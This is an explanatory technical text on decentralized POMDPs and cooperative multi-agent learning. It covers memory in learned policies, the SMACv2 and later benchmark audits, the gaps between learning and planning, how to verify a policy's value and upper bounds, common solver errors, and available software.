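An agent in a long problem can't store a value for every history, so most methods use a recurrent neural network, which keeps a fixed-length list of numbers and updates it after each observation. The network resembles a finite-state controller with learned memory states and transitions. If it hasn't learned to retain an early observation, the agent can't use that observation when it matters later.

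High scores on standard benchmarks are evidence that these networks handle private information well only if the benchmarks require it. The best-known benchmark is SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. In each of its 14 scenarios, a team of agents fights an army run by the game's built-in AI, and each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view. By 2022, learning algorithms won nearly every battle in most scenarios.

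Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether agents need to observe the battle at all. Using QMIX and MAPPO, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic, they trained policies that received only the agent's identity and the current stage number, so each agent could learn only which action to take at each stage. These blind policies did worse overall than ordinary ones, but training produced a good blind policy on all but four maps. On several maps, blind MAPPO policies did as well as ordinary ones.

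Ellis and colleagues also trained a network to predict QMIX's joint values without seeing any features of the battle. Its typical error was below 12% of the average value in all but one scenario. The original battles always start with the same units in the same places, so agents can memorise what to do, much as the optimal policy for the broadcast channel is a fixed sequence of actions.

SMACv2 randomises each side's unit types and starting positions, and gives units their true sight and attack ranges, subject to a minimum attack range. Each of the game's three races has five maps, from 5 units against 5 to 20 against 23. Ellis and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with three random seeds. The blind policy failed on every map. Hiding all the features raised the prediction error by at least 12 percentage points on the five-unit maps, compared with at most 7 on the original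 maps. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles on the maps with equal armies and very few with 20 units against 23. IPPO, which is MAPPO with a separate critic for each agent, did almost exactly as well as MAPPO, so the centralised critic added little.

Randomness makes observations necessary, but it doesn't force agents to rely on what their teammates know, so Ellis and colleagues added an extended challenge to make them do so. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Each other agent gains the same ability with probability p, and otherwise cannot see that enemy for the rest of the battle. When p = 1, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps with six units against five. They struggled when p = 0 and did hardly better when p = 0.5. To do well, an agent would have to infer from its teammates' movements which enemies they can see.

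A broader audit appeared in 2026. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios from seven benchmark suites, with ten seeds each, once with recurrent networks and once with networks that use only the latest observation. Memory produced a statistically significant gain in 16 scenarios, or 43%:

| Benchmark | Scenarios where memory helped |
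|---|---|
| Particle worlds (simple navigation and signalling) | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax (jointly controlled robot bodies) | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, first version | 0 of 5 |
| Overcooked, second version | 0 of 11 |

The 43% depends heavily on how many Overcooked kitchens the sample includes. Overcooked accounts for 16 of the 21 scenarios where memory didn't help, and agents in its first version can see everything. Without Overcooked, memory helped in 16 of 21 scenarios. Hanabi players need to remember hints, so the Hanabi result doesn't show that the game can be played well without memory. Tessera and colleagues conclude that their baselines failed to use memory.

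SMAX is a fast imitation of SMAC. Agents with memory did better than agents without it on all nine of the original SMAX maps, while Ellis and colleagues found that agents need few observations on many SMAC maps. These findings are compatible because a recurrent network can count stages, which an agent must do to follow a fixed schedule of actions.

Tessera and colleagues also measure how much one agent's history helps to predict a teammate's action once the teammate's own history is known, and they report positive values in 26 scenarios. For agents that act separately, the true value is zero, because an agent's own history fixes the probabilities of its actions. The positive values probably come from estimation errors, so the memory comparison is the more reliable evidence.

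*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Hanabi, MaBrax and SMAX. Networks without memory sometimes matched or beat recurrent ones, and sometimes the learned policies barely depended on observations or history.

Researchers have begun to use the Dec-POMDP as a template for testing teams of language models. *MASBench* (2026) includes a grid world in which each agent sees only a small window around itself and must coordinate movement and item handling with the others. In another task, two agents hold different parts of the evidence for a question and must combine them in conversation. In Dec-POMDP terms, a message is an action for the sender and an observation for the receiver. The Dec-POMDP describes such teams well, but there are too many possible messages to use the planning methods from the earlier sections.

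### When sharing information makes learning tractable

Sharing observations during training doesn't make the problem easier, since the agents must still act on separate histories. Sharing them during execution does, but even that is not enough for efficient learning. Suppose two agents with three actions each earn a reward only if they play one particular sequence of ten joint actions. If their observations never change, sharing them doesn't help, and a learner has to try about half of the 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible sequences on average before it earns anything. A planner could find the rewarded sequence directly from the model.

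In 2023, Xiangyu Liu and Kaiqing Zhang identified two conditions that together make learning feasible. First, the agents must share enough information as they act, for example by learning each other's observations one stage late. Second, the observations must be informative, meaning that for any two distributions over states, the distance between the resulting distributions over joint observations is at least a fixed fraction of the distance between the state distributions. In Dec-Tiger, this fraction is 0.7 while both agents listen. It is 0 when an agent opens a door, so the game doesn't strictly meet the second condition, although opening a door also resets the tiger and makes old information useless.

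If observations are informative, old ones soon stop mattering, so the imaginary coordinator of Nayyar and colleagues can choose its prescriptions based on only a short, recent stretch of the shared information. For a problem of size n, computing time and the number of samples then grow roughly as n raised to a power proportional to log n, which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. Liu and Zhang also showed that the problem becomes intractable again without informative observations or without information sharing. Their main guarantee is for equilibria, and finding the best joint policy for a team requires further assumptions about the problem's structure.

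### What learning gives up

The usual deep learning methods have no such guarantee. Actor-critic learners with accurate history-based critics converge to a local optimum that is also an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can still be a poor joint policy. In Dec-Tiger, for example, it is an equilibrium for both agents to always open the same door.

Peralez and colleagues measured the loss on small problems by running two learners alongside their planner, oSARSA. One was independent Q-learning. The other was A2C (advantage actor-critic), which adjusts each agent's policy according to how much better an action turned out than expected. The learners ran under the same limits as the planner, and the table gives the best of three runs:

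| Problem | Stages | Planner | A2C | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | −0.78 | −1.30 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.91 | −184.71 | −165.42 |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 308.79 | 308.40 | 308.72 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 100 | 94.35 | 92.34 | 94.32 |
| Small grid | 100 | 78.37 | 56.92 | 47.79 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 255.18 | 152.52 | 124.73 |
| Box pushing | 10 | 224.26 | 54.69 | 223.48 |
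| Box pushing | 100 | 2,366.21 | 599.97 | 560.16 |

The learners nearly match the planner on recycling robots and the 3 × 3 grid, where the agents depend little on each other. On 100-stage Dec-Tiger they do slightly better than always listening, which is worth −200. Repeating A2C's ten-stage policy ten times, with left and right swapped where that helps, would give −7.8 or better. The table compares learning and planning with equal computing time. An hour on one core is very little for a learning method, so the results don't show the best that learning can achieve.

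With more agents the gap widens. For seven recycling robots over ten stages, the planner reached 185.50, independent Q-learning 91.07 and A2C 85.07.

All these problems are small enough to compare the learned policies with a planner's. When learning is the only option, a designer can estimate the learned policy's value from simulated runs but usually has no upper bound on the optimum. Training a second team that shares all its observations doesn't provide one, because that team may also fall short of its own best value. On ten-stage Dec-Tiger, A2C's −0.78 looks respectable next to the −20 for always listening, and a designer without the planner's 15.18 wouldn't know how far it falls short.

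## Checking how good a computed policy is

To judge a joint policy from a planner or a learner, a designer needs to know its true value, which is the reward the team will earn on average. The designer also needs an upper bound on the optimum, which limits how much a better policy could add. Knowing what very simple policies earn also helps, since a team that barely beats them has gained little from the computation.

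### Recomputing the value

The designer should compute the policy's value with a program that shares no code with the solver, as Koops, Junges and Jansen did for PF-MAA*. The backward recursion gives the exact value of any joint policy, but Karabulut and Braun note that the computation grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of agents. A faster exact method exists for policies with limited memory. Sinha and colleagues prove that the state, the latest observations and the agents' memory states together form a Markov chain, so the program only has to update the probability of each combination at each stage and add up the expected rewards. If each Dec-Tiger agent remembers three growls, there are 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 combinations per stage, however long the horizon.

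Without a table of probabilities, the designer has to simulate. If N independent runs have a mean total reward m and a standard deviation d, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the value is

> m ± 1.96 · d / √N.

Estimating a policy's value by simulation takes many runs, even for a small problem. The best policy for three-stage Dec-Tiger has an expected total reward of 5.19, but the standard deviation is 24.5 because a run can end with a reward of +20 or −100. With 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.48, and narrowing it to ±0.1 takes about 230,000 runs.

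The interval is misleading if the designer simulates many policies and reports the best result. Among 50 policies that are all worth 5.19, the one with the highest average after 10,000 runs each would appear to be worth about 5.74. Evaluating the chosen policy on a fresh set of runs removes this bias. Exact values don't have this bias, so reporting the best of several planning runs is legitimate when the values are computed exactly.

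Simulation can also miss rare but severe failures. Suppose a policy fails on average once in 20,000 runs and each failure lowers the return by 1,000,000, which reduces the policy's value by 50. There is a 61% chance that 10,000 runs contain no failure, in which case the confidence interval does not reflect this loss.

### Simple policies to compare against

The random policy, in which every agent picks its actions with equal probability, is the easiest baseline. In Dec-Tiger it earns −46.22 per stage, the average of the nine joint actions' expected rewards. It is a weak baseline here because, over 50 stages, a team that always listens and never opens a door covers 92% of the distance from the random policy's value to the best known upper bound.

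A policy that uses only the stage number and the latest observation is a more demanding baseline. RS-CPI, the risk-seeking policy iteration of Sinha and colleagues, can search for one if each agent has a single memory state. On 100-stage Mars it found one worth 252.63, while PF-MAA* reached only 234.06 with windows of two observations. Those windows allow every policy that uses only the latest observation, so PF-MAA*'s lower value came from its search, not from a lack of memory.

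Neither comparison shows how much better a policy could be. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that comparing approximate solvers with one another can't detect a failure to find good policies, since all of them may miss the same one. Detecting such a failure requires an upper bound on the optimal value.

### An upper bound for long horizons

Any upper bound on the value of a team that shares its observations is also an upper bound for the real team. The shared problem has a single decision maker, so POMDP solvers such as HSVI can supply the bound. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) presents a bound that takes more preparation than the usual starting bound but the same amount of computation to evaluate at each belief. Many other POMDP planners only estimate the value of the policy they found, which is a lower bound on the shared problem's value and so can't serve as an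 upper bound for the team. Even the exact shared value can be far too high. For ten-stage Dec-Tiger it is 60.51, while the real optimum is 15.18.

TR-MAA* (terminal-reward multi-agent A*), from *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, starts with hypothetical policies that may depend on everything that has happened, including the states. A long list of constraints then restricts these to ordinary policies by requiring each agent to act the same way in any two runs that look the same to it. Removing constraints keeps every ordinary policy available, so the maximum can rise but can't fall.

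TR-MAA* removes the constraints on the later stages by letting the agents act on their own observations for r stages and then revealing the state to all of them. The first r stages become a short Dec-POMDP with an extra final reward equal to the best value of the remaining h − r stages from the revealed state.

A tighter version shares the agents' observations at stage r but reveals the state only after they have acted once more. If b is the belief from the shared observations, the extra reward is

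> max over a of Σ b(s) · Q(s, a, h − r), summed over all states s,

where Q is an upper bound on the value of the last h − r stages when the team starts in state s with joint action a. The maximum is outside the sum, so the team must choose one joint action for all the states it considers possible. Suppose one stage of Dec-Tiger remains and the shared growls leave the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. If the state is revealed first, the stage is worth 20. If it is revealed afterwards, the team does best to listen, for −2. For the whole three-stage problem with r = 2, the first version gives a bound of 16 and the second 13.02.

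The planner computes Q by the same method, so with r = 5, solving a 100-stage problem involves solving problems of 99, 94, 89 and so on down to 4 stages. Each starts from a known state, so the number of beliefs doesn't grow with the horizon. Dec-Tiger needs at most 18 starting points for each length, one for each state and joint action. The planner skips joint actions that couldn't attain the maximum even if the team saw the state throughout.

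### A poor policy or a loose bound

Koops and colleagues ran PF-MAA*, TR-MAA* and the older exact solver RS-MAA*, whose highest open score is also an upper bound when it doesn't finish. The table adds better policies from other sources. The gap is the difference between the last two values, as a percentage of the bound:

| Problem | Stages | PF-MAA* policy | Best policy | Best bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
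| 3 × 3 grid | 100 | 94.35 | 94.35 | 94.38 | 0.03% |
| Box pushing | 100 | 2,433.51 | 2,433.51 | 2,453.43 | 0.8% |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 234.06 | 255.18 | 265.73 | 4.0% |
| Small grid | 100 | 75.97 | 82.14 | 97.56 | 15.8% |
| Dec-Tiger | 50 | 81.03 | 84.89 | 101.32 | 16.2% |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.91 | 170.91 | 206.44 | 17.2% |

Peralez and colleagues found the better policies for Mars and the small grid. On box pushing, the remaining gap between the policy's value and the bound is 19.92, a fifth of the reward for pushing the large box once. That bound comes from TR-MAA*, because RS-MAA* ran out of memory beyond ten stages. A bound that assumed the team could see the state throughout would be 2,628.14, nearly ten times as far from the policy's value.

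In their conclusion, Koops and colleagues write that their policies reach "at least 99% of the optimal value" at long horizons. The box-pushing result supports this, but the Dec-Tiger result doesn't. Their 50-stage Dec-Tiger policy is worth 80% of the upper bound, and a better one is easy to build. Repeating the three-stage routine 14 times is worth 72.67, and following it with the best eight-stage policy adds 12.22, for a total of 84.89. The published policy is therefore worth at most 95.5% of the optimum.

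A test at a short horizon would have revealed this shortfall, because PF-MAA*'s eight-stage policy is worth 8.36, which is 3.86 below the optimum. Its 50-stage value is the same 8.36 plus the value of 14 rounds of the routine. Agents must remember more than three observations to gain the missing 3.86.

The bound is also loose. For ten-stage Dec-Tiger, TR-MAA* gives a bound of 19.59, while the optimum is 15.18. For 50 stages its bound is 204.84; the 101.32 in the table comes from RS-MAA*. From 50 to 100 stages, TR-MAA*'s bound rises by 4.64 per stage and RS-MAA*'s by 2.10, while the three-stage routine earns 1.73 per stage. Dec-Tiger is an unfavourable case for TR-MAA* because the state it reveals is what the agents listen to find out. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap of 16.43 is due to the bound.

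These results suggest a few ways to narrow a gap:

- Run the policy solver and the bound solver at a horizon where the exact optimum is known, and see which one misses it.
- Combine results. The highest value of any policy and the lowest valid bound both count, whichever solver produced them.
- Give the bound solver the best known policy, so that it can discard more of its search. This cut running time by up to half and memory use by up to three quarters in Koops and colleagues' tests.
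- Vary r. On 100-stage Mars, the bound was 273.37 with r = 3, 276.54 with r = 5 and 269.24 with r = 6.

### What the benchmarks test

A small gap on a benchmark is strong evidence of a good method only if the benchmark is hard. Early papers mostly used Dec-Tiger and the broadcast channel. Seuken reports that memory-bounded dynamic programming solved the broadcast channel for 100,000 stages within 24 hours, apparently optimally, and calls for a new, larger benchmark, to which box pushing was one response. Box pushing and the Mars problem have the most possible policies of any problems in the MASPlan collection, the usual source of Dec-POMDP benchmarks.

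Sinha and colleagues found that a problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Their policies that react only to the latest observation come close to the best known values on Mars and box pushing, but Dec-Tiger, the smallest of the three problems, requires memory. They call the box-pushing policy near-optimal, but over 100 stages its value is below the best known by about the reward for two pushes of the large box.

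These policies still use the stage number, which can replace some memory. In the box-pushing policy, when robot 1 sees an empty space, it moves forward at the first stage but turns towards the small box at the second. An empty space at the second stage means that one of the robots failed to move, so they can't yet push the large box together. Without the stage number, robot 1 could not tell the two situations apart.

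Sinha and colleagues want benchmarks that have large state spaces and require memory for good performance. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* similarly calls for learning benchmarks that force agents to ground their behaviour in observations and use memory to reason about one another. It finds room for improvement even in SMACv2. Tessera and colleagues have released their diagnostic tools, which a designer can run on a new learning task before relying on its scores.

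### Common errors and their signs

Because the exact values for short Dec-Tiger problems are known, many errors in a solver or model produce recognisable numbers:

| Error | Sign in Dec-Tiger |
|---|---|
| Agents see each other's growls at once | 10.82 for two stages instead of −4 |
| Agents see each other's growls one stage late | 8.82 for three stages instead of 5.19 |
| Agents see the reward | At least 10.49 for six stages instead of 10.38 |
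| Wrong transitions or rewards | The random policy doesn't earn −46.22 per stage |
| The misprinted observation rows | Listening once, then opening the door away from the growl, is worth −38.68 instead of −14.18 |
| Merging that loses information | The "optimal" value rises when merging is switched off |
| A heuristic that is too low | A known policy beats the "optimal" value |

A two-stage test would miss late sharing because the value stays at −4. The random policy ignores observations, so it can't reveal errors in the observation table.

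Visible rewards reveal less information. At the end of the three-stage routine, both agents listen with probability 0.065. If they then see a reward of −2, they know that the tiger hasn't moved, so they can still use the growl that follows in the next round. Having three growls instead of two raises the value of that round by 1.61, which adds 0.10 to the six-stage value on average.

One can test directly for any leak by replaying a run with one agent's observations unchanged and its partner's altered. The first agent's actions must stay the same.

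Errors from merging and heuristics that are too low can both produce an "upper bound" that a real policy exceeds. FB-HSVI's published results imply a bound of 223.75 for ten-stage box pushing, but Koops and colleagues found a policy with a value of 224.28 and concluded that some of FB-HSVI's bounds are invalid. The highest score in a PF-MAA* search is not a valid bound either, because the search considers only policies with short windows and discards some of those.

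Published tables can also contain copying errors. Peralez and colleagues list 636.28 as FB-HSVI's value for 40 stages of box pushing, but Koops and colleagues list that number for 30 stages and 774.14 for 40. If Koops and colleagues are right, Peralez and colleagues' solver beats FB-HSVI by 166.93 at 40 stages instead of 304.79. Rounding causes smaller errors. Koops and colleagues list a policy worth 3.720 for the six-stage small grid, above the exact optimum of 3.717, apparently because an earlier paper had rounded the value to 3.72.

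### Software

The MADP Toolbox is still the natural starting point. It reads the standard problem format and includes GMAA*-ICE. *A Review of Platforms for the Development of Agent Systems* (2020) also lists its base classes for writing new planners. The toolbox's main published description dates from 2017, so a designer should check when it was last updated and that it compiles before building on it.

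Koops and colleagues have archived the code for PF-MAA* and TR-MAA* on the research repository Zenodo. The archived copy doesn't change, which helps anyone reproducing the results but means it doesn't receive fixes. In 2024 they could not find an available implementation of FB-HSVI or of the genetic search, so they copied the results for those methods from the original papers.

Most of the newer general-purpose tools, such as the open-source package *POMDPPlanners* (2026), are for problems with one agent. These single-agent tools can help with the shared-observation version of a problem if they compute upper bounds.

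Any software should reproduce known optimal values before a designer trusts it on a new problem. The optimal values for Dec-Tiger with two, three and four stages are −4, 5.19 and 4.80. Koops and colleagues provide two harder tests, with exact values of 4.4739533 for the seven-stage small grid and 2.1923737 for the seven-stage 3 × 3 grid.
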